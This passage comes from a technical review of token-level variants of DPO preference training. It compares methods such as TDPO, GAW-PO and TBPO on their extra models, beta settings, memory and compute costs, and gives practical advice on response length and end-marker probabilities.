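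Averaging over the shorter response also leaves out the end of the longer one. When the chosen response is longer, the loss lowers the probability of the rejected response's end marker but omits the chosen one's, which ought to favour longer answers. On 200 dialogue prompts, TBPO nevertheless gave the shortest answers of the methods tested, and it had the best length-controlled win rates. Its average on the six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was 61.0 with Mistral 7B, against 59.3 for DPO, and 70.5 with Llama 3 8B, against 66.2. The main comparisons do not vary β, and none of these scores measures how far the probabilities of individual tokens fell.

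### Choosing a method

The table compares the evidence. "Extra models" means models besides the one in training and the reference.

| Method | Extra models | Values of β in the comparisons above | Token log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | none | 0.1 for the DPO baseline | Slower growth in summed KL, single tokens not shown |
| SparsePO | none, or a small mask network | 0.01 to 20 | Larger KL than the baselines |
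| Se-DPO | a small credit network | not varied | Ranking tracked, but not the size of the extremes |
| TIS-DPO | two | not varied | Not shown |
| TLRS-DPO | none | not stated | Fewer rises on rejected tokens, falls not targeted |
| GAW-PO | a temporary adapter | 0.002 to 0.2 | Not reported |
| TBPO | a small network, or none | not varied | Not shown |

If a small β makes the model collapse, the easiest thing to try is a constant weight on the rejected response, which takes one line of code and no preparation. Only a weight of 0.489 has a published result, so a developer should test a few values, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, at two or three values of β. Gradient-based weights are worth the extra effort when the data contain a lot of code or the developer plans many runs on the same dataset.

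These methods also differ in memory use. DPO needs only one number per token from the reference model, so a developer can save these numbers before training and then unload the model. GAW-PO and TIS-DPO add one more number per token. TDPO needs the reference model's full next-token distribution at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that takes about 150 megabytes in a 16-bit format for a pair with 600 tokens, or about 9 terabytes for 60,000 pairs, so in practice the reference model has to stay in memory throughout training.

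TIS-DPO needs the most compute of these methods if its two extra models have to be trained. At 40 GPU-hours per run, training them would take about 80 GPU-hours before the main run starts, more than GAW-PO's preparation. Prompting one existing model in two different ways takes less compute, but the weights then depend on how well the prompts separate good answers from bad ones.

The choice of method depends partly on the data. Learned masks suit tasks where a few words decide the preference, such as sentiment. GAW-PO needs rejected answers that share correct content with the chosen ones, because otherwise it has little to protect. TBPO discards the end of the longer response, so it wastes data when the two responses differ greatly in length. Ji and Wan's penalty suits a model that has learned to produce phrases from rejected answers, such as unsafe advice, but not one that gives too little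 probability to tokens it needs.

If the earlier test of restoring a single token identifies the end marker as the problem, the developer can set that token's weight to zero in rejected responses and leave every other weight at 1. This removes the direct push against stopping, while the model still learns where to stop from the chosen responses. No published experiment has tested this change, and it might make answers too short, so the developer should compare answer length and quality with the original run. Updates to shared parameters can still lower the end marker's probability indirectly. Repeating the token-level measurement on the same held-out responses will show whether this has happened.
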